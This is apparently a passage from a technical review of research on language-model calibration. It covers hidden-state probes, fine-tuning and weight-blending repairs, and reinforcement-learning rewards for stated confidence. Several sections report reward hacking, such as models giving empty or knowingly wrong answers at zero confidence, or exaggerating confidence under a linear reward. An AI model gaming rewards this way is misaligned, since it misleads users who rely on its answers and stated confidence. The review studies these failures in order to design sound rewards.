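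Those gains are over a weak baseline, which scored each answer separately by its average log-probability per token, without showing the model the options together. Kadavath and colleagues had already warned that a model needs to see the options to give calibrated probabilities. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the direction would beat the model's probabilities for lettered options.

The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, where the direction, fitted on 50 examples from that test, raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 29 to 80 per cent. A direction fitted on science questions added only 5 to 13 points in the three smallest models. The hidden states may hold information about misconceptions that the output does not reflect. But the direction fitted on TruthfulQA may also have captured the wording of the test's correct answers, since many of them deny a popular belief in similar terms.

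The method did not transfer to free text. When Armstrong and colleagues used the direction to choose among five generated answers to each trivia question, accuracy fell from 36.0 to 35.3 per cent, although choosing the best answer every time would have given 46.7 per cent.

### Hidden information and missing information

The best evidence that models have information about their accuracy that they don't express comes from work on stated confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes work by Miao and Ungar, who compared the direction in the hidden states that predicts accuracy with the direction that drives the confidence a model states. The two were nearly at right angles, so the stated confidence hardly depends on the accuracy signal. Miao and Ungar could bring it closer to the accuracy that a probe predicted from the hidden states by adjusting the activations.

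A probe can miss errors that a model makes every time, as happened in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation: hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether it is true. Some invented answers produce a distinctive pattern that a probe can detect easily, but others produce hidden states that largely overlap with those of factual answers, and standard detectors fail on them. If a model had firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its hidden states would probably look much like those of a model that had learned the right answer.

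## Experiments that repair the weights after preference training

Probes and fitted temperatures leave a model's weights unchanged. Some researchers have instead changed the weights of preference-trained models to make the models' own probabilities calibrated again. This is riskier, because changing the weights can also damage the model's knowledge, its ability to follow instructions and its refusals. It is also a more direct test of whether a model can be calibrated and helpful at the same time.

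Two repairs have attracted the most attention. One trains the preference-trained model a little further on questions with known answers, and the other blends that model's weights with those of the base model.

### Fine-tuning on the correct letter

Xiao, Hou and colleagues start from the finished model because developers often release nothing else. They repaired four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three had been trained with DPO: the Tulu version of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral. They describe the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model, but they say it was fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which sounds more like supervised fine-tuning.

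The training set had 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). Each prompt gives the question and its options and asks for a single letter. Calibration-aware fine-tuning, or CFT, then minimises

−log p(correct letter | question and options).

CFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, despite its name. Xiao and colleagues tried adding a term for calibration error, found that it made little difference at this stage, and reported the version without it. The loss is a proper scoring rule on the answer letter, so CFT restores the incentive to be calibrated that base training provided and preference training did not.

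The regularised version, RCFT, trains the model to predict the words of the question as well as the answer, which raises accuracy a lot but makes the model overconfident. It adds a calibration term to hold down this overconfidence. In every pass through the data, RCFT sorts the training questions into bins by the model's top confidence and finds the accuracy in each bin. It then sets a target for each question, in which the top option gets the bin's accuracy and the other options share the remaining probability in their existing order. The calibration term penalises the model by its squared distance from this target.

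Suppose 200 questions fall in the confidence bin from 0.9 to 1 and the model gets 140 of them right. The target for the top option is then 0.70 on all 200. This corrects the average confidence but doesn't identify which 60 answers are wrong.

The table shows results on 2,000 test questions from the same three sources.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy, CFT (%) | Accuracy, RCFT (%) |
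|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 83.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 60.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1 | 66.1 | 85.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 83.0 |

CFT removed most of the calibration error, and accuracy rose slightly. ECE also fell on ARC-Challenge, which was not used in training, from a range of 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069.

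Changing the weights may not have been necessary. In the same experiments, a fitted temperature left Llama with an ECE of 0.113 on the three training sources, far worse than CFT. But when Jin and colleagues fitted a temperature to the same model on a similar mix of questions, they got an ECE of 0.022, about as good as CFT, without any training. In Xiao and colleagues' own results, temperature scaling roughly tied with CFT on ARC-Challenge for Llama and beat it for Vicuna. It also beat CFT for all four models on the original sources by class-wise ECE, which covers the probability of every letter, not just the chosen one.

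RCFT's accuracy gains also call for caution. RCFT was 15 to 19 points more accurate than CFT on the three training sources but about equally accurate on ARC-Challenge, so the models had apparently learned something specific to those sources. Overlap between the training and test questions would have this effect, but the paper does not establish that there was any.

### Win rates after the repair

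Xiao and colleagues checked whether the repaired models were still helpful using two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. For each prompt, a language model compares two replies and picks the better one. In the head-to-head comparison on AlpacaEval, GPT-4 chose between the repaired model's reply and the original model's, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no change. Arena-Hard compared the repaired model's replies with GPT-4's.

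| Model | CFT wins against original (%) | RCFT wins against original (%) | Arena-Hard, original | Arena-Hard, CFT | Arena-Hard, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 51.7 | 46.8 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 43.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 46.5 | 50.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 62.5 | 46.1 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 49.8 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 18.0 |

The repaired models lost five of the eight head-to-head comparisons, two with CFT and three with RCFT, mostly by small margins. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate near 50 per cent is about 1.8 points, and the worst losses are roughly two standard errors from a tie. "Little or no loss" is a fair reading, but the paper's claim that both methods preserve quality on all benchmarks is slightly stronger than the results support.

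The repaired OLMo's 62.5 per cent win rate against the original is too large to be chance, but it is hard to interpret. Against GPT-4o, the repaired model did slightly worse, winning 22.9 per cent of comparisons to the original's 24.2. AlpacaEval's judges are known to favour longer replies, so a change in length could have produced the head-to-head win without making the replies more useful. Vicuna scored only 1.0 on Arena-Hard, which left little room for the score to fall if the repair did harm.

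Xiao and colleagues also measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the reply that annotators had preferred in UltraFeedback, a set of paired replies. CFT raised this rate slightly for every model. But the measure is poor evidence about helpfulness, because it uses replies that other models wrote, and Vicuna, a usable chat model, scored only 0.23 when chance would give 0.5.

### Is there a limit to calibration at high accuracy?

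Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between CFT and RCFT with a theory based on a\*, the highest accuracy among all models with zero ECE. A model less accurate than a\* is in the "calibratable" regime, where it can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. Above a\* is the "non-calibratable" regime, where some calibration error must remain. On a conference poster, they describe a "fundamental trade-off" between ECE and accuracy in this regime.

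They support this with bounds on the average distance between a model's probabilities and those of the best calibrated model. For any accuracy a, some model with that accuracy has a distance of at most 2 × |a\* − a|, and every such model has a distance of at least C × |a\* − a|, where C is a positive constant no greater than 1. They also prove that a model's class-wise ECE is never larger than its distance. So if a\* is 60 per cent, some model with 70 per cent accuracy has a class-wise ECE of at most 0.20.

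A model above the threshold may still be calibrated. The distance has a lower bound, but ECE can be smaller than the distance, even zero. A model can be far from one calibrated model because it is close to another. The paper's examples include two perfectly calibrated models that are far from each other, one that gives every option 25 per cent and one that is always certain and always right.

Any model can be calibrated without losing accuracy. Suppose an overconfident model answers A on 500 questions, and the correct answer is A on 400 of them, B on 50, C on 30 and D on 20. Whenever the model would answer A, we can replace its probabilities for the four letters with 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and do the same for the other three answers using their own frequencies. The model still answers A on those 500 questions, but its confidence is now 0.80, which matches its accuracy. If another letter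 had been correct more often than A, the replacement would switch the answer to that letter and accuracy would rise.

So for every model there is another that is at least as accurate and has zero ECE. Therefore a\* is the highest accuracy any model can have, and the non-calibratable regime is empty. The paper's assumptions allow this replacement, because its bounds on the distance assume that a model can represent any probability distribution.

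The replacement does not reduce accuracy, but it has two drawbacks. The frequencies hold only for questions like the ones used to count them. The new model also has at most four levels of confidence, one for each letter, so it loses most of its discrimination.

Xiao and colleagues say that the best calibrated model depends on the current state of language models, which suggests a more charitable reading of a\* as a limit on what present training methods achieve. Such a limit could well exist, but then the bounds no longer apply, and the evidence has to come from experiments. The relevant experiment varied the weight on the calibration term in RCFT. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then ECE.

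| Weight | Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | Vicuna-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6 / 0.088 | 83.2 / 0.122 | 88.5 / 0.100 | 90.9 / 0.098 |
| 0.4 | 84.1 / 0.154 | 73.2 / 0.162 | 84.3 / 0.177 | 80.9 / 0.132 |
| 1 | 83.4 / 0.090 | 60.2 / 0.047 | 85.1 / 0.099 | 83.0 / 0.098 |
| 1.8 | 43.7 / 0.018 | 38.8 / 0.105 | 49.0 / 0.004 | 42.2 / 0.037 |
| Calibration term only | 24.8 / 0.000 | 22.9 / 0.013 | 27.7 / 0.003 | 26.7 / 0.002 |

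At the paper's recommended weight of 1, the term reduced accuracy by 3 to 23 points and clearly improved ECE only for Vicuna. A weight of 0.4 worsened both accuracy and ECE for every model. Used alone, the term reduced the models to random guessing, which is a trivial way to get a low ECE.

This looks like a defect of the calibration term rather than a general law. The target keeps the model's current order of options, so when the model gets a question wrong, the term favours the wrong answer and counteracts the rest of the loss. Fitting a temperature to the models in the first row would have left their accuracy unchanged at 83 to 91 per cent, and probably lowered their ECE as well. Xiao and colleagues do not report that comparison.

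### A second run of CFT

In August 2026 Jin and colleagues, a team overlapping with the original one, tested CFT again on the same four models as a baseline for their own method. This time CFT did not restore calibration. After training on questions like those in the test, all four models had an ECE close to 0.24, compared with 0.02 to 0.07 in the original paper. For every model except Mistral, that was worse than no repair.

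Unlike the original, the second run used larger batches, a loss that included a small calibration term, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ rather than 5 × 10⁻⁶. The learning rate is the most likely cause of the different result. With larger updates over five passes through a few thousand questions, a model can memorise the answers, and near-certainty then lowers its loss on those questions. Accuracy in the second run rose by between 5 and 12 points, which also suggests heavier training. If this explanation is right, CFT works with light training but does harm when the training is too heavy, and a developer would need held-out questions to know when to stop.

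Jin and colleagues' own method, CALM, trains the model on ordinary examples while also adjusting a pair of temperature-like numbers for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are chosen to spread out the model's probabilities as much as possible on held-out questions while keeping the training loss near its minimum. The idea is that finished models are nearly always overconfident, so spreading out the probabilities moves them in the right direction. But the objective includes no criterion for when to stop, and the researchers chose the training settings that gave the lowest ECE.

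With training on general instructions and testing on multiple-choice questions, CALM lowered ECE for every model, most of all for Mistral, from 0.335 to 0.082. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8 to 51.6 per cent, and over three runs with different random seeds its ECE averaged 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121. Llama's results were also unstable, and it lost 5.8 points on average across five general benchmarks. Vicuna and OLMo kept their accuracy and had stable results, but they were less miscalibrated to begin with. When questions like those in the test were available, fitting a single temperature to them beat CALM on all four models.

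### Blending the base and finished models

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, whose measurements of released pairs showed large losses of calibration in Gemma and Qwen, tried to recover some of it by averaging weights. If a base model and its finished version have the same architecture, each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and the blend is

blended weight = (1 − λ) × base weight + λ × finished weight.

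At λ = 0.9, a weight that post-training had moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.29. The main results come from interpolating along an arc instead of a straight line, but the two methods give almost the same numbers. Blending needs no training, answer key or GPUs, but it does need the weights from before and after post-training, which only the developer has for commercial models.

The formula for the optimum of reward training, which multiplies a reply's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, suggests why this might work. If log-probabilities changed in proportion to the weights, a blend would give

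old probability × exp(λ × reward/β),

again rescaled, which is what training with a stronger KL penalty of β/λ would have produced. A 60/40 split that post-training had moved to 92/8 would come back to 80/20 at λ = 0.5. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide. It does predict that blending weakens everything the reward taught, including the parts that developers want to keep.

In the headline results, blending improved both accuracy and calibration. On BBH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-8B at λ = 0.9 got 51.0 per cent right with an ECE of 0.074, while the unblended finished model got 50.7 per cent with an ECE of 0.198. On GPQA, the blend at λ = 0.7 scored 33.0 per cent, higher than either of the models it combined, and ECE fell from 0.320 to 0.065. Accuracy gains were larger for larger models, exceeding four points on MMLU-Pro for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter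 versions of Gemma 3. Setting λ above 1 made Gemma-3-12B less accurate and more overconfident.

Blending changes accuracy, so it does more than rescale confidence. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier report ECE but not AUROC, so we don't know whether blending improves discrimination.

### What blending costs

Blending in the base model makes models worse at following instructions. IFEval tests this skill with instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or ending a reply with a certain phrase. The table compares IFEval scores with ECE on MMLU-Pro for finished models and for blends that are 10 or 50 per cent base model.

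| Model | IFEval, finished (%) | IFEval, 10% base (%) | IFEval, 50% base (%) | ECE, finished | ECE, 10% base | ECE, 50% base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0 | 39.2 | 23.7 | 0.191 | 0.064 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 56.8 | 51.4 | 0.451 | 0.277 | 0.148 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.1 | 76.2 | 47.5 | 0.533 | 0.430 | 0.265 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.6 | 77.6 | 51.9 | 0.478 | 0.341 | 0.219 |

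The Llama blend that produced the headline result on BBH had lost nearly half its IFEval score. Blending in a small share of the base model hardly affected Gemma's instruction-following, but it left ECE above 0.3, which is still severe overconfidence. No blend of these four models had both an IFEval score within ten points of the finished model's and an ECE below 0.25. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier call their blends "Pareto-superior", meaning better in one respect and no worse in another. That is true of accuracy and calibration on the same benchmark, but not when instruction-following is included.

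Blending with the base model also weakens other skills from post-training. In an equal blend, Gemma-3-12B's score on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 55.8 to 43.0 per cent. *CFA* (2026), a paper on forgetting, reports a similar loss in a small vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning to navigate. Blends of that model with its base scored more than 15 points lower on navigation than the paper's own method.

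Blending did help with variety on NoveltyBench, which scores both the number of distinct ideas and their quality. Finished models tend to give the same few answers to open-ended requests, and base models give varied but often poor ones, but some blends of Gemma-3-12B gave useful replies with more variety. On SimBench, which asks models to predict how groups of people answer surveys and behave in experiments, the best blend scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the finished model and 7.7 for the base model. The SimBench result is some evidence that the lost calibration included information about how much people disagree.

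The largest drop was in safety. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language where higher scores are safer, Gemma-3-12B fell from 86.4 to 58.2 with only a 10 per cent base share, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge rose by a few points at most.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that blends add no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model and no blend is less safe than the base model. Their own figures don't quite support the claim about safety, since every Qwen blend scored below the base model's 60.3 on ToxiGen, though never by more than 2.5 points. The point about downloads is reasonable for people who go looking for a dangerous model, but it doesn't address the risk to ordinary users of a product whose developer has replaced the finished model with a blend.

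Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*, applied blending to self-training, a different kind of training in which models learn from their own correct solutions to mathematics problems. They measured confidence with a yes-or-no version of P(True). Blending barely changed ECE for Llama-3-8B (0.494 to 0.492) and slightly worsened it for Qwen-3-8B (0.179 to 0.190). But the starting versions of these models were just as badly calibrated by this measure, at 0.496 and 0.196, so there was no lost calibration to recover. Qwen-3-4B is a better test, because self-training had raised its ECE from 0.093 to 0.273. Blending lowered it only to 0.240.

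### What the tests count as helpful

Whether a repair seems to leave a model helpful depends heavily on the test. With a 10 per cent base share, Gemma-3-12B gained 1.6 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but lost 0.9 on IFEval and 28 on ToxiGen. Someone who checked only the first two would have concluded that blending did little harm. Xiao and colleagues ran no safety test, so nobody knows whether CFT causes a similar loss. CFT changes the model less than blending does, which is a reason for some optimism.

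Win rates come closest to what people usually mean by helpfulness, since they compare whole replies to realistic requests, but what they measure depends on the requests. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) sorted the prompts in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard by type and found that AlpacaEval has more open-ended instructions, while Arena-Hard leans towards coding and mathematics. A judge comparing two computer programs rarely has reason to reward or penalize an honest "I'm not sure".

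More importantly, CFT may have passed these tests because it hardly affected conversation. It trained the models to answer one kind of prompt with a single letter, while the judges read replies to quite different prompts. If those replies were as confident as before, the win rates would stay about the same whatever users think of hedging. The results show that a developer can repair letter probabilities without making a chat model worse, but not that people would find the model just as helpful if it expressed calibrated confidence in its replies.

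### From lettered options to free text

A repair to letter probabilities might not affect free-text answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training and the chat template both affect calibration, and a single-letter prompt is very different from an ordinary conversation. Xiao and colleagues list free-form generation as future work.

In the nearest attempt, Jin and colleagues adapted CFT to short free-text answers, trained on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and tested on TriviaQA. They computed ECE from sampling confidence, with 20 replies to each of 300 questions. The average ECE of the four models was 0.085 with no repair and 0.133 after CFT. Using the best of three calibration-term settings for each model lowered the CFT average to 0.111, still worse than no repair. Only Vicuna benefited. CALM did better, with an average of 0.067, but most of its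 advantage came from Vicuna and Mistral.

Some of these gaps are small enough that the method of measurement matters. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), which introduced this version of ECE, compares two ways of computing it. The usual way picks the most common answer and uses its share of the same replies as the confidence. When several answers are about equally common, that share tends to be too high, because the top answer's lead is partly due to chance. The other way avoids this by picking the answer from some replies and measuring its share in others. The paper proves that the calibration error is then smaller on hard questions.

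Supervised repair of stated confidence has a different weakness: it can bring confidence closer to a model's accuracy while making it a worse guide to which answers are wrong. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a supervised stage called CalibSFT cut the ECE of reasoning models from 34.4 to 14.2 per cent on tests similar to the training data and from 46.9 to 25.5 per cent on others. On those other tests, however, AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

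The repairs have also been tried only on fairly small models. The largest tested is Gemma-3-27B, and CFT and CALM have been tested only on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Blending raised accuracy more in larger models, but Gemma-3-27B blended in equal shares still had an ECE of 0.219, about six times that of its base model.

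## Experiments that reward accurate confidence during training

The repairs above correct a model that is already overconfident. Developers can instead reward accurate confidence while a model is still learning to answer. PPO-C was one attempt, but its reward was linear in the stated confidence, so a model could increase its reward by exaggerating its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoided this by building the Brier score into the reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

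### The RLCR reward

The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, and then writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

z − (q − z)².

With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. By the algebra for the Brier score, the squared penalty averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

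p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The best q is therefore p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving its most likely answer. If A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and B has 30 per cent, answering A with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and answering B with 0.3 earns 0.09. This matches Christiano's description of a helpful model, which says "A" every time and expresses its doubt in words.

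The correctness term is essential because, without it, a model can get the maximum reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The expected reward at the best q would be −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when p is either 0 or 1. A model that answered "Tuesday" when asked for the capital of France, with a confidence of 0, would therefore get more than the −0.24 expected from an honest attempt with a 60 per cent chance of being right. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only the Brier term, a model already trained for correctness began to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and both its accuracy and its calibration error fell to zero.

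The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit, so a bonus of 1 for correctness may not outweigh it. The expected reward for an honest report is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and guessed the next. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. When trained with the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4 per cent of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

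### Results in and out of the training domain

The main experiments trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. One set of models was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which need facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that many were hard or impossible to answer from the text. Another set was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with RLVR, which rewards only correctness. The last three columns are averages over question sets outside the training domain.

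| Training data | Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere (%) | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
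| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination while lowering accuracy in the training domain by less than one point. Calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. ECE there was still poor, at 0.21 or 0.25, and the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

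The comparison with RLVR somewhat favors RLCR, because the RLVR model was not trained to state its confidence. A stronger baseline is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.07. On the other question sets, its ECE of 0.24 was close to RLCR's, but its AUROC was only 0.58.

RLCR also has the model write a short analysis of what might be wrong before it states its confidence. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while dropping the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement in calibration evidently comes from the reward.

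### Which rewards pay for wrong answers

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from the "Tuesday" problem. They consider any pair of smooth functions in which a right answer with confidence c earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c). A model never gains by giving a less likely answer or misreporting its confidence if the pair meets three conditions:

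- c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0 at every c, so that a small change from an honest confidence gains nothing on average.
- As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- Near zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

An honest model's expected reward is c f(c) + (1 − c) g(c). By the first condition, the slope of this expression is f(c) − g(c). This difference starts at zero or above and never decreases as c rises, so a likelier answer never has a lower expected reward.

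RLCR barely passes this test, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If a developer doubles the weight on the Brier term, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1/2.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to decisions about when to trust an answer. A user might act on an answer only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold t, gaining 1 if the answer is right and losing t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. At a threshold of 0.75, the user loses 3 for a wrong answer. Averaging these gains and losses over users with every threshold from 0 to 1, with weights of 2(1 − t), gives exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model to serve users with different thresholds, giving more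 weight to those who tolerate errors.

To test whether bad incentives matter in practice, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, on a HotpotQA variant with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness with a doubled Brier term | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
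| Correctness with the logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier term only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Under the faulty rewards, the model lost the largest share of its accuracy on hard questions, where, in theory, wrong answers receive the highest reward. It sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That counts as a wrong answer under the reward, but a user might well prefer it to a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right.

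The theory is better at predicting which behavior a reward favors than at predicting the results of training. The doubled Brier term reduced accuracy to almost nothing on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, but barely changed it on another set, Big-Math. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores meets all the conditions, yet it still lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 13 to 20 points.

### The cost in accuracy

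RLCR's best possible policy loses no accuracy, but training may not reach it. Ma and colleagues reported that on the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy was 40.0 per cent after training on correctness alone and 32.8 per cent after RLCR. That set has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

Three other papers compared RLCR with correctness-only training: *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). The table shows their averages within the training domain beside the earlier ones.

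| Source | Model and task | Accuracy, correctness only (%) | Accuracy, RLCR (%) | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4 | 56.5 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2 | 65.3 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
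| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6 | 68.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1 | 55.3 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9 | 54.8 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6 | 66.0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5 | 52.1 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

ECE fell in all nine comparisons, and accuracy fell in eight. The median loss in accuracy was about one point, but the Llama model lost more than seven. That model had already learned reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and its calibration improved the least of Lee and Lee's three models.

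Lee and Lee's own method has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward penalises any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered more than half of the accuracy the Llama model had lost, bringing it back to 56.7 per cent, and lowered ECE to 0.25.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

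Ma and colleagues think the loss of accuracy comes from a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration. Suppose a model is overconfident overall but tends to be more confident when it is right. Reinforcing its correct replies then makes confident replies more common, whereas reducing overconfidence requires making them rarer. They prove that under these conditions the two updates push the model in opposing directions.

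The proof assumes that each reply has a fixed confidence, so average confidence can fall only if the model changes which replies it gives. A model that writes its confidence after its answer can also keep the answer and write a lower number.

Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness. It rewards the confidence only for closeness to a target that mixes the attempt's correctness score with the success rate of its group of attempts. On five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO averaged 60.8 per cent accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128. When the researchers removed this separation of rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent and ECE rose to 0.258.

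Other teams have only partly reproduced DCPO's advantage over RLCR. Fan and colleagues found DCPO four points more accurate than RLCR on mathematics but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.22 against 0.16. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, DCPO was slightly less accurate than RLCR on mathematics but slightly better calibrated.

DCPO's choice of distance may be part of the problem. It penalises the absolute gap between confidence and target, which Tan and colleagues point out isn't a proper score. The earlier model succeeds on six of eight attempts, with hybrid targets of 0.875 for successes and 0.375 for failures. If it can't distinguish its successes from its failures, reporting 0.875 every time gives the smallest average gap, because most attempts have that target. Under a squared penalty, the best report would be 0.75.

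### When a model writes only a few numbers

A reward can reinforce only behaviour that the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, three models from the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies before this kind of training, and stated high confidence even when they were wrong. A model that almost never writes 0.3 is almost never rewarded for it. The paper proves that training pushes the model towards each number in proportion to how often the model already writes it.

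During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC didn't improve. The model mostly switched between a few high confidence values, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower. On the mathematics benchmarks, however, the RLCR model's AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the starting model.

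The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised training stage before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 attempts at each question and replace the confidence stated in each attempt with the average of that attempt's score and the question's success rate. They then select training examples so that every confidence level appears equally often. The model learns to state confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

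This stage alone made discrimination worse outside the training domain, but it improved every measure when followed by RLCR. The table compares RLCR with and without this stage.

| Test | Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | RLCR | 65.3 | 0.145 | 0.824 |
| Mathematics | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2 | 0.086 | 0.863 |
| General questions | RLCR | 44.0 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
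| General questions | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also lowered ECE and raised AUROC for four other methods of training confidence, including DCPO. It seems to work by giving the model a wider range of confidence scores to try, so that it can then learn from the reward when to use each one.

### Reading confidence from two special tokens

Fan and colleagues attribute the problem to the written number itself. If a model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 half the time after the same answer, its average squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. In general, the extra error equals the variance of the written number. The reward also scores only the number the model happened to write, which makes it a noisy signal for learning a better one.

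Their method, CREDO, adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has answered and analysed its uncertainty, the method reads the probabilities of the two tokens and calculates

confidence = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)].

If the high token has a probability of 0.6 and the low one 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. This readout is differentiable, so one can calculate exactly how a small change in each weight would change the confidence. Training can therefore reduce the squared error directly, as in ordinary supervised learning, while reinforcement learning continues to improve the answers. CREDO also counts attempts more heavily when the confidence and the outcome disagree.

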